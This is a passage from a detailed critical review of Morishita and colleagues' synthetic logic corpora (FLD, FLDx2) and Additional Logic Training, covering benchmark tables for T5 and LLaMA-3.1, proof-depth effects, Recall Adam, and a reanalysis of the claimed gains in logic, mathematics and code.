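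The better evidence for the axioms comes from the tests made with FLD's own generator. On the critical-thinking rules, the model trained on the axioms scored 93.6%, against 94.0% for the model trained on those rules. On the "if" rules, it scored 80.7%, against 82.2% for the model trained on them. Neither of the other two models came close to the axiom-trained model's score on the axioms. The argument from completeness predicts this pattern, and templates can't easily explain it, because all three corpora used one template for each type of formula and the same small vocabulary size. This is still near transfer, because the same program generated all three corpora.

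### EntailmentBank

Each task in EntailmentBank is to prove a scientific statement from facts such as "the milky way is made of stars". Morishita and colleagues trained T5-large, a bigger version of the model, for 10,000 steps on a synthetic corpus with proofs up to five steps deep, then for another 10,000 steps on all 1,313 EntailmentBank training examples. They used all the examples because the human proofs looked so different from the synthetic ones that they expected a few hundred to be too few. A second model, based on RoBERTa, checked proof steps.

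The benchmark has three tasks. Task 1 supplies only the facts the proof needs, Task 2 adds distractors, and Task 3 supplies sentences a search program retrieved from a larger collection. A proof counts as correct only if every part is correct. The table gives the percentage of correct proofs and its variation over six runs.

| Synthetic training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 ± 0.9 | 31.2 ± 0.7 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |
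| RuleTaker | 39.4 ± 0.9 | 32.0 ± 0.8 | 8.2 ± 0.8 |
| FLD | 39.2 ± 1.2 | 32.6 ± 1.0 | 8.3 ± 0.7 |

Synthetic training helped a little on every task. The gains of about two points on Tasks 1 and 3 are probably real, given six runs each, even though the training sentences were nonsense and the test proofs were about real subjects such as fossils and the moon. But FLD did no better than RuleTaker. The largest difference between them is 0.6 points, well within the variation between runs.

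Morishita and colleagues explained the tie by the length of the proofs. People reason in big steps, and a single step in a human proof may correspond to a long chain of axioms. T5 was bad at long chains even after training on them, so it could not use the axioms' full generality. This explanation fits their results on proof depth, described below. It also suggests adding some rules that cover bigger steps directly to the training data. FLDx2, the team's 2024 corpus, has a wider range of rules.

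But the equal gains could have other explanations. Many of the human-written steps depend on knowing what words mean, so logical rules of any kind may not help much with them. Training on all the EntailmentBank examples may also have evened out differences between the two corpora's effects. Finally, both corpora gave the model 10,000 training steps of practice at selecting facts from a list and writing proofs in the right layout, which the baseline did not get. If this practice produced the gains, two corpora with very different rules would be expected to help equally. The control suggested earlier, a corpus of invalid proofs in the same layout, might have settled whether the gains came from this practice or from the logic.

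In Task 3, the baseline picked exactly the right set of facts only 8.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the model trained on RuleTaker and 9.7% for the model trained on FLD. About 90% of each model's proofs were therefore wrong because of the facts chosen, regardless of the quality of the deduction.

The team also published six errors that the baseline made and the FLD model avoided. To show that rocks cannot form fossils, both models started from the fact that fossils come from the remains of living things. The FLD model added that rock is a nonliving thing, while the baseline added only that "cannot means not be able to", which doesn't advance the proof. In another case, the baseline concluded that the distance between the stars in the Milky Way "is light years", when it should have said only that the distance can be measured in light years. The team selected these cases because FLD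 had fixed them, though they do look like real improvements in reasoning. It published no matching list of errors that FLD introduced, or of errors that RuleTaker also fixed.

### Proof depth

The remaining experiments changed one feature of the training corpus at a time. For proof depth, Morishita and colleagues compared training on proofs up to three steps deep with training on proofs up to eight steps deep, and tested both on the deeper kind. They did this once with the "if" rules and once with the axioms. Proof accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

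| Rules and training depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If" rules, up to 3 | 83.3 | 88.7 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 42.9 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 36.1 |
| "If" rules, up to 8 | 70.8 | 93.5 | 53.0 | 47.5 | 40.0 | 42.9 | 41.3 | 44.3 | 37.7 |
| Axioms, up to 3 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 62.5 | 18.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Axioms, up to 8 | 100.0 | 95.9 | 59.1 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

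With the "if" rules, a model trained only on proofs up to three steps deep still solved over a third of those eight steps deep. With the axioms, accuracy was close to zero from about five steps on, even for the model trained on proofs that deep.

The team's explanation is that there are too many possible proofs. If a model has $A$ rules to choose from at each level of a proof of depth $d$, the number of possible proofs is very roughly

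$$A^d$$

At a depth of eight, two "if" rules give 256 possible combinations, while ten axioms give 100 million. At a depth of three, they give 8 and 1,000, which would explain why the two sets of rules are much closer on short proofs.

These results count against one simple version of template learning, in which the model memorises the shapes of whole proofs. Such a model would have no memorised shape to use for an eight-step proof after seeing only three-step ones. With the "if" rules, T5 must have learned a step that it could repeat. The test used the same templates as training, so the results do not show whether T5 learned that step as logic or as a way of matching one sentence pattern to another.

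Answer accuracy on the same axiom exercises looks very different. The baseline in this table is again a T5 trained on only 300 exercises.

| Model and measure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, correct proofs | 75.0 | 64.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Baseline, correct labels | 75.0 | 82.4 | 77.3 | 78.9 | 76.7 | 70.4 | 70.6 | 77.1 | 71.1 |
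| Trained on axioms up to 8, correct labels | 100.0 | 95.9 | 91.5 | 78.9 | 71.2 | 60.6 | 51.8 | 47.1 | 45.2 |

At depths of four and more, the baseline produced no correct proofs but gave the right label at least 70% of the time. Guessing would be right a third of the time with three labels, or half the time if these exercises included no "unknown" ones. FLD may contain a cue to the label that a model can learn from 300 exercises. Alternatively, some of the proofs may have been roughly right but failed the scoring, which was stricter than in earlier work.

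More surprisingly, training on 30,000 exercises lowered label accuracy at these depths. A trained prover may have learned to answer "unknown" whenever it can't complete a proof. Its answers would then better reflect what it can prove, but they would be less accurate than the baseline's if the baseline had a cue to rely on. This is only a guess, because the published scores aren't broken down by label.

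### Wording, formulas and distractors

In each of the other three comparisons, the team trained one model on a corpus with a particular feature and another on a corpus without it, gave both models 300 exercises with the feature, and measured their proof accuracy on such exercises.

| Feature | No corpus | Corpus without the feature | Corpus with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied wording | 24.8 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
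| Compound formulas | 31.0 | 46.0 | 66.8 |
| Distractors | 31.0 | 56.7 | 66.8 |

The comparison of wording bears most directly on template learning. It used two training corpora, one with a single template for each type of formula and 100 words for each part of speech, and the other with up to five templates and 5,000 words. The models trained on them scored nearly the same, 70.4% and 70.7% respectively, averaged over four test corpora. Morishita and colleagues concluded that T5 had already learned in pre-training that "If A, then B" and "A leads to B" mean the same thing, so it did not need to learn this from a logic corpus.

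After training on a corpus with a single set of templates, T5 scored 65.3% on exercises with varied wording, compared with 24.8% for the baseline. Both models had already seen the same 300 exercises in the varied wording. So most of what T5 learned from the single-template corpus was not specific to those templates. But this was an easy test of that, because the 300 exercises gave the model a chance to learn the new templates beforehand, and the new templates came from the same program as the old ones.

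RuleTaker has a version whose sentences were reworded by crowdworkers. Clark and colleagues' RoBERTa scored only 66.6% on it without seeing any reworded sentences in training. The T5 prover trained on ordinary RuleTaker got 93.0% of the labels and 91.3% of the proofs right after training on 300 reworded exercises. The models differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the 2020 model did depend on templates and that a few hundred reworded examples are enough to overcome most of that dependence.

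Compound formulas mattered much more. A model trained only on simple statements scored 46.0% on exercises with compounds, against 66.8% for the model trained on compounds. Transfer was better in the other direction. The model trained on compounds scored 71.6% on simple exercises, against 77.9% for the model trained on simple statements. The team thought that pre-training on human text teaches compounds poorly because people seldom spell out what "not", "and" and "or" imply, for instance that "A or B" does not imply A. However, compound formulas also produce longer and more tangled sentences, and a model might fail on those for reasons unrelated to logic. The lack of any effect from varied wording makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

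Distractors gave a smaller gap of 10.1 points, also in one direction only. The model trained with distractors scored 75.2% on exercises without them, close to the 76.4% scored by the model trained on such exercises. In a "proved" exercise without distractors, every fact belongs in the proof, so a model can learn to use every fact it sees. That shortcut fails when distractors are present. The gain is therefore best understood as the removal of a shortcut learned from exercises without distractors, a form of surface learning that template variety would not have prevented.

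In all three comparisons, the corpus with the feature also supplied the test, which gave the model trained on that corpus an advantage. For wording, that advantage was about one point. If it was similar for the other two features, it accounts for little of their effect.

### GPT-4 and later models on FLD

Morishita and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on FLD, giving it ten solved exercises and an instruction to reason step by step. Its proof accuracy, already low on ordinary FLD, fell to 3.2% on the version with proofs up to eight steps deep, where it got 49.4% of the labels right. A small T5 trained on all 30,000 exercises reached 44.4% on proofs and 72.2% on labels. GPT-4 drew conclusions that didn't follow, used distractors, made mistakes with double negatives and rarely answered "unknown". The team took these results as a sign that specialised training was essential for large models.

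Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, tested newer models on 1,100 new FLD exercises with up to 19 steps. With ordinary prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o got between 53.0% and 58.3% of the labels right, and DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, got about 77%. GPT-4o was not far above the 45% that always answering "proved" would have scored, since 100 of the exercises were "unknown" and the rest were evenly split between "proved" and "disproved". Zhou and colleagues also had another language model check the solutions step by step. It found every step valid in 7.6% of GPT-4o's solutions and 13.1% of DeepSeek-R1's, so the gap between correct labels and valid proofs remained.

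The newest scores on FLD are for small, cheap models. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 exercises, half labelled "proved" and half "disproved". GPT-5.4-nano got 66.1% of the labels right when it answered directly and 77.0% with a chain of thought. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite got 74.8% and 87.5%. Guessing would give 50%, and the scoring ignored the proofs, so these numbers are not comparable with GPT-4's from 2023.

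Larger models probably do much better, judging by similar tests. On the generated logic problems of *QMFOL* (2026), Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 99.03% and GPT-5.4 scored 97.40% at a high reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 scored only 60.31% with reasoning switched off, so its high score depended partly on working through the problems at length. On the largest proofs in an updated version of *JustLogic* (2025), another synthetic deduction benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 84%. GPT-4's failure is therefore no longer a good reason to think the strongest models need a deduction corpus. Some of them may already have been trained on one, but their developers publish too little about their data to tell.

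Writing proofs is still harder for models than choosing labels. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) used a program to check formal proofs by 24 models. On a basic task in propositional logic, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct proofs for 94% of the problems and GPT-4.1 for 35%. No model came close to solving the hardest tasks. Models also often wrote invalid steps that they correctly rejected when shown them in isolation.

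## 2024: How Additional Logic Training works

By 2024, Morishita and colleagues had moved from T5 to the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-3.1. They called their method Additional Logic Training (ALT) because the logic exercises supplement a model's ordinary pre-training. They built a new corpus for it, Formal Logic Deduction Diverse (FLDx2), and designed it around four principles, most of which address something a model might wrongly infer from a set of exercises.

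### Arbitrary content

Modus ponens works whatever F and G stand for, but no exercise states this. A model has to infer it from examples, which may also support other conclusions. In the conference keynote *Can We Teach Logical Reasoning to LLMs?*, Morishita (2026) illustrated this problem with an argument about the Earth's seasons. The Earth orbits the Sun, and if it orbits the Sun, it has four seasons, so it has four seasons. A model can get this right just by knowing that the Earth has four seasons.

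A model that learns a rule from a few exercises about the Earth might learn to apply modus ponens to anything, only to sentences containing "Earth", or only to astronomy. All three rules fit the exercises equally well. Any finite set of examples is compatible with endlessly many generalisations, a problem philosophers have discussed since David Hume. Morishita raised the possibility that a learner might favour the simplest rule, but his solution was to change the data. A single exercise about a magnetic teapot eliminates both narrower rules, and exercises about thousands of unrelated things eliminate many more.

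FLDx2 therefore fills its formulas with random words from a vocabulary of about 100,000, taken from WordNet, a large database of English words.

### Insufficient premises

A corpus that contains only valid steps could teach a different bad habit. Morishita and colleagues considered a model that has seen many exercises of this form:

$$\frac{F \qquad G \qquad (F \land G) \rightarrow H}{H}$$

Here $\land$ means "and". If the model then sees only F and the rule that F and G together imply H, it may wrongly conclude H, because H was the next line in every training exercise that contained F and such a rule.

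The principle is to include exercises with insufficient premises, so that "write H when you see F and the rule" sometimes gives the wrong answer. Of the principles, this one most directly targets surface-template learning. Betz and colleagues' corpus had no such exercises, and Clark and colleagues' RoBERTa sometimes didn't change its answer when a needed fact was removed.

FLDx2 includes such cases in two ways. Some exercises are labeled "unknown", as in FLD, and each exercise has 0 to 20 distractors, which the team calls adversarial because they resemble the facts that the proof needs. The rule about the heron and the moss in the teapot exercise was one of these distractors.

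Varying the number of distractors also makes the number of facts a weaker cue to the label. Suppose that every "unknown" exercise had one fact fewer than a "proved" one before the program added distractors. If each number of distractors from 0 to 20 were equally likely, guessing between the two labels from the count alone would be right at most 52.4% of the time. Varying the number of distractors doesn't deal with the combinations of cues that Zhang and colleagues found.

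### Many rules and proof lengths

FLD used only the axioms, since every other valid rule follows from them. FLDx2 adds well-known derived rules, bringing the total to about 50. The additions include the syllogism, contraposition (from "if F then G" to "if not G then not F") and De Morgan's laws, which describe how "not" combines with "and" and "or". The proofs have one to eight steps.

One of De Morgan's laws shows what the extra rules change. It lets a model infer "not F and not G" from the premise "not (F or G)". To derive the same conclusion from the axioms, the model must suppose F, conclude "F or G", notice that this contradicts the premise, and infer "not F". It must then do the same for G and combine the results. This takes three levels of proof, compared with one using De Morgan's law.

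The rough 2023 estimate of the number of possible proofs, $A^d$ for $A$ rules and depth $d$, is 1,000 for three levels with ten axioms, but only 50 for one level with 50 rules. So the additional rules make some proofs much easier to find, which should reduce the problem that the team had blamed for FLD's tie with RuleTaker on EntailmentBank. But they make any step that they don't shorten harder, because the model has 50 rules to choose from instead of ten.

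### Varied wording

People can express the same formula in many ways, so the last principle is to vary the wording. FLDx2 has more templates than FLD and nests them inside one another. One template for "if A and B, then C", slightly simplified, allows two basic forms:

- If [A and B, as a clause], then [C, as a clause].
- [A and B, as a noun phrase] [a verb of causing] [C, as a noun phrase].

Each bracket is a smaller template with its own options. The noun phrase can be "A and B" or "that A happens and B happens", and the verb can be "cause", "result in", "lead to" or "bring about". If A is a storm, B a protest and C a delay, the program can produce:

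- If the storm happens and the protest happens, then the delay happens.
- The storm and the protest cause the delay.
- The storm and the protest lead to the delay.
- That the storm happens and the protest happens brings about the delay.

The two forms, two noun phrases and four verbs yield nine sentences. If the program can also replace any "happens" with "occurs", the total rises to 28. Morishita and colleagues found it impractical to count all the sentences their templates allow, but observed at least dozens per formula.

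Some of these sentences are not exact translations. In ordinary English, "the storm and the protest cause the delay" suggests that there was a storm, while a conditional with "if" does not. A model trained on FLDx2 has to treat such sentences as plain conditionals, which is correct in the exercises but not always in news articles.

In 2023, Morishita and colleagues found that varied wording and a larger vocabulary gave T5 almost no benefit. The 2024 study tested both again on larger models, using versions of FLDx2 that each lacked one feature.

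### The four corpora compared

Morishita and colleagues compared FLDx2 with FLD, RuleTaker and PARARULE-Plus, a corpus of facts and "if" rules much like RuleTaker's.

| Feature | RuleTaker | PARARULE-Plus | FLD | FLDx2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 100 words or fewer, chosen by hand | 100 words or fewer, chosen by hand | About 15,000 words | About 100,000 words |
| Distractors | Random formulas | Random formulas | Random formulas | Formulas resembling the needed facts |
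| Deduction rules | 2, both for "if" | 2, both for "if" | 13 axioms | About 50, including the axioms |
| Steps per proof | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8 |
| Expressions per formula | A few | A few | Up to five templates, which can nest | Dozens or more |

The distractors in the 2023 corpus and FLDx2 differ less than the table suggests. The 2023 generator already made near-copies of the formulas in a proof, and FLDx2 extends that idea.

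FLD and FLDx2 use the same method to build proofs but differ in vocabulary, rules, distractors and wording. If a model does better after training on FLDx2 than on FLD, the comparison alone doesn't show which of these differences was responsible. The gap between FLDx2 and the two older corpora is even harder to interpret, because they differ in everything the table lists.

### The training recipe

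The training was short. Both LLaMA models were base models, and each made one pass through 100,000 exercises totaling about 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 1,000 per exercise. With 256 exercises in each batch, this took about 390 weight updates. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for the 8-billion-parameter model and $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for the larger one.

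The model received the facts and hypothesis as a prompt and learned to produce the proof and the label. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) computed only on the model's output. Including the prompt in the loss would also have trained the model to predict invented facts, such as that the teapot is magnetic. Morishita gave this as the reason for leaving it out, since the aim was to teach reasoning.

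The precaution only partly works, because the proofs also contain invented statements. In the teapot exercise, the model must still learn to write "the heron sings" as an intermediate conclusion. Memorising it helps less because the model can derive it from the prompt, but the updates still raise the probability of this odd sentence.

### Recall Adam

Training a network on new material can make it lose old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, because the updates change the weights that store them. Morishita and colleagues thought deduction corpora posed a particular risk, since a model that absorbs many random facts might lose some real ones. An obvious remedy would be to train on some of the original pre-training text at the same time, but that text is often unavailable or too large to use.

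Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, proposed a substitute that needs only the pre-trained weights. Their optimizer, Recall Adam, modifies Adam, a standard method for updating a network's weights. They start by assuming that the pre-trained weights $\theta^*$ are at a minimum of the pre-training loss. Close to a minimum, a smooth function is shaped roughly like a bowl, so one can estimate how much worse the model has become at its original task from how far its weights have moved:

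$$\mathrm{Loss}_S \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\gamma \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply the penalty rises. An earlier method, Elastic Weight Consolidation, gave each weight its own steepness, depending on how much the old task relied on it. Estimating those values requires the old data, so Chen and colleagues used one value for every weight. The penalty therefore restricts an unimportant weight as strongly as one that the model needs to remember real facts.

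The optimizer combines this penalty with the loss on the new task, $\mathrm{Loss}_T$:

$$\mathrm{Loss} = \lambda(t)\,\mathrm{Loss}_T + (1-\lambda(t))\,\mathrm{Loss}_S, \qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

The balance $\lambda$ rises from near 0 to near 1 as the number of updates, $t$, increases, with the midpoint at $t_0$ and a speed set by $k$. For example, with $k=0.1$ and $t_0=250$, two of the values that Chen and colleagues tried, the new task has a weight of 0.7% at update 200, 50% at update 250 and 99.3% at update 300. By the end, the penalty has almost disappeared. Chen and colleagues started their models from random weights, so in the early updates the penalty pulled the models towards the pre-trained weights. In a model that starts from the pre-trained weights, the penalty is zero at first and grows only as the model moves away from them.

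Recall Adam also applies the penalty separately from Adam's usual scaling, so the penalty acts on every weight at the same rate. Ordinary Adam scales down the updates of weights that have had large gradients, the values used to work out how each weight should change. If the penalty were scaled in the same way, it would constrain those weights less than others.

BERT did better with Recall Adam than with ordinary fine-tuning on seven of eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and the average gain was 1.1 points. Those tasks involved classifying or scoring text rather than writing it. *AdaptSum* (2021), which applied Recall Adam to a summarising model, cautioned that success with BERT-like models might not carry over to further pre-training of models that generate text. For ALT, Morishita and colleagues set the penalty coefficient to 4,000 for the 8-billion-parameter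 model and 2,000 for the larger one, compared with 5,000 in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

### Training without Recall Adam

Morishita and colleagues trained both LLaMA models on PARARULE-Plus with and without the penalty to find out whether it mattered. The table gives average scores across the benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Untrained | PARARULE-Plus with Recall Adam | PARARULE-Plus without Recall Adam |
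|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.9 | 48.1 | 43.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 60.0 | 60.4 | 58.8 |

Training on logic exercises without the penalty made both models worse, the smaller one more so. When the penalty was added, both performed about as well as they had before the training.

The team's explanation, that invented facts had displaced real knowledge, doesn't fit the results very well. If it were right, scores should have fallen most on tests of knowledge. But when the smaller model trained without Recall Adam, its score on the MMLU exam questions barely changed, from 65.3% to 64.9%, while its average on mathematics fell from 39.6% to 29.1%. Its score on BBH with a chain of thought and no solved examples fell from 36.5% to 6.3%.

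The tasks with the large losses require a model to write out its working before answering, whereas MMLU requires only a choice between options. So the model may have kept its knowledge but started answering in the style of a PARARULE-Plus proof, or stopping too soon. With no solved examples in the prompt to correct this, either change could ruin a BBH score. In that case, Recall Adam would have protected the model's way of answering more than its knowledge. This is a guess from the pattern of scores, and reading the model's failed answers would test it better.

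PARARULE-Plus is also an odd corpus for testing whether random facts displace real ones, because its vocabulary is at most 100 words. FLDx2 has a vocabulary about 1,000 times as large and far stranger sentences, so it could cause more forgetting, but its varied wording might also make a model less likely to answer in one fixed style. The published comparison without Recall Adam covers only PARARULE-Plus, so it is unknown how much the optimizer contributed to the FLDx2 results.

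## 2024: Which benchmarks improved after Additional Logic Training

After one pass through the FLDx2 exercises, both LLaMA models' average scores rose in every group of benchmarks that Morishita and colleagues tested, but the gains varied widely. The table lists these averages in percent, starting with the tasks most like the exercises. Most prompts included five solved examples.

| Group | 8B before | 8B after | Gain | 70B before | 70B after | Gain |
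|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 42.8 | 52.2 | 9.4 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 8.7 |
| Natural language inference | 65.4 | 70.7 | 5.3 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 2.4 |
| Mathematics | 39.6 | 43.2 | 3.6 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 3.3 |
| Code | 35.4 | 38.0 | 2.6 | 46.2 | 52.4 | 6.2 |
| Commonsense and science | 60.7 | 61.5 | 0.8 | 67.7 | 68.5 | 0.8 |
| MMLU | 65.3 | 65.5 | 0.2 | 78.7 | 79.5 | 0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 35.8 | 36.4 | 0.6 | 50.7 | 54.4 | 3.7 |

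The team's headline claim was a logic gain of "up to 30 points", which *Toward Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2025), a journal article, repeats. That gain was on one benchmark, RobustLR, and is more than three times the average logic gain. The claim of "up to 10 points on math and coding" is true only of coding, since the largest gain in mathematics, by the 8B model, was 8.9 points. *LLMに論理推論を教えられるか?* (Morishita, 2024), a talk in Japanese, gives the average gains as well as the largest ones, which makes the results easier to judge.

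### Logic: generated and human-written tests

Nine benchmarks make up the logic average. Two are new here: bAbI, a set of simple computer-generated tasks, and ART, in which the model chooses the likelier explanation of events in a short everyday story.

| Benchmark | Written by | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustLR | Program | 43.2 | 62.6 | 49.6 | 81.6 |
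| LogicNLI | Program | 28.5 | 42.0 | 34.9 | 50.9 |
| AbductionRules | Program | 52.4 | 85.5 | 84.0 | 95.7 |
| bAbI (deduction) | Program | 48.7 | 55.8 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| FOLIO | People | 50.0 | 54.5 | 58.9 | 66.7 |
| LogiQA | People | 39.6 | 42.8 | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| AR-LSAT | People | 20.7 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 25.0 |
| ReClor | People | 28.7 | 29.4 | 33.7 | 36.3 |
| ART | People | 73.4 | 76.1 | 85.4 | 85.5 |

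The 70B model gained an average of about 15 points on the four program-generated tests and 3.8 on the five human-written ones. For the 8B model, the gains were 18.3 and 2.3. Across all benchmarks, the average gain was 4.4 points for the 70B model and 4.1 for the 8B, but 3.2 and 2.4 without the generated tests.

The human-written tests also require careful reading and often common sense, so a model that had become better only at deduction might still improve less on them. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the models learned templates, but it does mean that the logic average is better evidence of near transfer than of reasoning in ordinary prose.

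On FOLIO, the best of these tests for measuring transfer to ordinary prose, the 70B model gained 7.8 points and the 8B model gained 4.5. One FOLIO problem that the training fixed doesn't look much like any of the training exercises. In it, Ava's rent covers no utilities, Noah's rent doesn't cover heating, and heating is a utility. The 70B model couldn't determine whether both have to pay the heating bill before the training, but correctly answered that they do afterward.

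The results on admission tests are less encouraging. AR-LSAT questions have five options, so guessing would score about 20%. The 8B model did no better than that before or after training, and the 70B model finished only 5 points above it. The ReClor results are harder to interpret because, before training, the 70B model scored 33.7% on ReClor but 64.3% on LogiQA, which has similar questions. Its low ReClor score may be partly due to how the test presented the options.

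Morishita and colleagues were surprised by the improvement in abduction, which means guessing a missing premise from a conclusion. In their example, a person comes home to a broken window and a ransacked room and infers a burglary. They suggested that abduction and deduction share logical fundamentals. But the improvement was mostly on AbductionRules, which closely resembles the training exercises. On ART, which is much closer to the burglary example, the 70B model gained 0.1 points and the 8B model 2.7. A general improvement in abduction should have shown up more clearly on ART.

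The team also published four logic problems that the 70B model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and took a very simple one as a sign of "genuine logical reasoning ability". In three of the four, the untrained model had answered "neutral", meaning that the hypothesis did not follow, when it did. Training could have fixed these errors by improving the model's reasoning or by making it answer "neutral" less often. FLDx2 has equal numbers of "proved", "disproved" and "unknown" exercises, so it might have changed how readily the model used each label. In the fourth problem, the untrained model made the opposite error. It concluded from facts about a lazy, immodest man named Rhett that he was confused, and the trained model correctly answered that this did not follow. The published scores don't break errors down by label, which would show whether the model had merely changed how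 often it chose each one.

### Natural language inference

| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELP | 46.4 | 47.9 | 45.8 | 51.3 |
| RTE | 74.6 | 83.1 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| MNLI | 68.1 | 75.3 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| SNLI | 72.6 | 76.5 | 82.6 | 82.3 |

HELP, where answers depend on words like "all" and "no", is the closest of these tests to formal logic. Of the tests in this group, the 70B model improved most on HELP and the 8B model improved least on it, so the results don't show that logic training consistently helps most on the test closest to formal logic.

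Morishita and colleagues concluded that the models had combined everyday knowledge from pre-training with their new logical ability. They gave two examples that the 70B model got right only after the logic training. In one, the model had to infer that a dancing woman is moving. In the other, it had to infer that a choir singing at a church is not singing at a baseball field, which depends on knowing that people can't be in two places at once.

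Both examples come from SNLI, the one test in the group on which the 70B model didn't improve. Its score fell by 0.3 points, so training must have introduced about as many SNLI errors as it fixed. The examples therefore show that some answers improved, but not that the model became better at this kind of problem. The 8B model's gains of 3.9 to 8.5 points on SNLI, MNLI and RTE are stronger evidence for the team's conclusion, though they might also reflect a better grasp of what the labels mean.

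### Mathematics

Morishita and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, in three ways and counted each as a separate score. They counted one score each for MATH and MathQA, another set of word problems.

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, standard prompt | 50.2 | 53.6 | 80.9 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 51.5 | 56.4 | 75.2 | 80.4 |
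| GSM8K, chain of thought, no examples | 39.5 | 48.4 | 65.4 | 73.0 |
| MATH | 14.1 | 14.3 | 23.7 | 24.4 |
| MathQA | 42.8 | 43.3 | 55.0 | 55.4 |

Nearly all the improvement was on GSM8K. If each benchmark counted only once, the average gain in mathematics would be about 2.1 points for both models.

The team considered the gains reasonable because predicate logic is a prerequisite for mathematics. This explanation would be more convincing if the gains had appeared on MATH, whose competition problems require far more logic than simple arithmetic word problems. Perhaps these models were too weak at algebra and geometry for better deduction to help them on MATH, but the team's explanation still doesn't account for why the improvement was concentrated in simple word problems.

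Answer format probably explains some of the improvement. The largest gains, 7.6 points for the 70B model and 8.9 for the 8B, came when the prompt had no solved examples showing how to lay out a solution. Even after training, both models did worse without examples than the untrained models did with them. So the training may have partly replaced the examples, by teaching the models to write out steps and finish with an answer. But both models also gained about 5 points with examples and a chain of thought, and format is less likely to explain that.

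The small changes on MATH and MathQA are hard to distinguish from noise. The published margin for the untrained 70B model on MathQA is 0.9 points either way, more than twice the gain. The margins for trained models look smaller, but they may be too optimistic. The paper describes its margins as standard deviations over five seeds (runs with different random numbers). On GSM8K, however, the untrained 70B model's margin of 1.1 points is exactly what one would expect from a test with 1,319 problems:

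$$\sqrt{\frac{0.809 \times 0.191}{1319}} \approx 0.011$$

The trained model's margin is 0.4, close to the same kind of estimate divided by the square root of five. If the team calculated it that way, the margin leaves out some of the uncertainty, because five runs on the same 1,319 problems add no new problems.

### Code

The 70B model's most surprising result is in code, where it gained 6.2 points, more than in mathematics or natural language inference, even though the exercises contain no programs. MBPP is a set of short Python problems, MBPP+ applies stricter tests to problems from that set, and MultiPL-E translates Python problems, including HumanEval's, into other programming languages.

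| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 22.6 | 25.9 | 32.3 | 42.6 |
| MBPP | 31.6 | 34.0 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| MBPP+ | 38.1 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 52.5 |
| MultiPL-E, C++ | 21.7 | 23.0 | 29.8 | 38.7 |
| MultiPL-E, Go | 63.0 | 67.1 | 76.6 | 78.6 |

HumanEval has only 164 problems. The 70B model solved 53 of them before the additional logic training and about 70 afterwards, so the 10.3-point gain amounts to 17 problems. The 8B model solved about five more than before.

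With only 164 problems, each of the 70B model's two scores has a standard error of nearly 4 points. If the two versions of the model had attempted different problems of the same kind, the 10.3-point gain would be just under two standard errors (about 5.3 points each). Both attempted the same problems, which makes the comparison more precise, but how much more depends on how many answers changed. The net gain of 17 problems would be unlikely to arise by chance if training corrected 27 answers and spoiled 10, but borderline if it corrected 47 and spoiled 30. Morishita and colleagues published neither margins of error for the code scores nor the number of answers that changed.

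All ten scores in the table rose, which makes pure chance less likely, but the benchmarks share many problems, so they provide less evidence than ten independent scores would. Before training, the 70B model scored 76.6% in Go and 32.3% in Python, a very strange gap for a language model, especially on such similar problems. At least one of these scores probably depends on something other than programming ability, such as whether the model stops writing at the right point or how the scoring program extracts its code. If something like that made the Python score too low, training could have raised it without making the model a better programmer.

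The team argued that logic and programming are linked because other studies had found that training on code improves logical reasoning. Those findings make a link plausible, but they don't show that logic exercises improve coding ability.

### BBH with and without help

BBH is hard to rank by similarity to the exercises because its tasks are so varied. But Morishita and colleagues tested it both with and without solved examples and a chain of thought, which helps separate improvements in reasoning from effects of format.

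| Solved examples | Chain of thought | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 61.9 | 65.3 | 82.1 | 83.6 |
| 3 | No | 44.9 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 65.4 |
| None | Yes | 36.5 | 38.7 | 50.1 | 60.8 |
| None | No | 8.2 | 11.3 | 6.5 | 11.4 |

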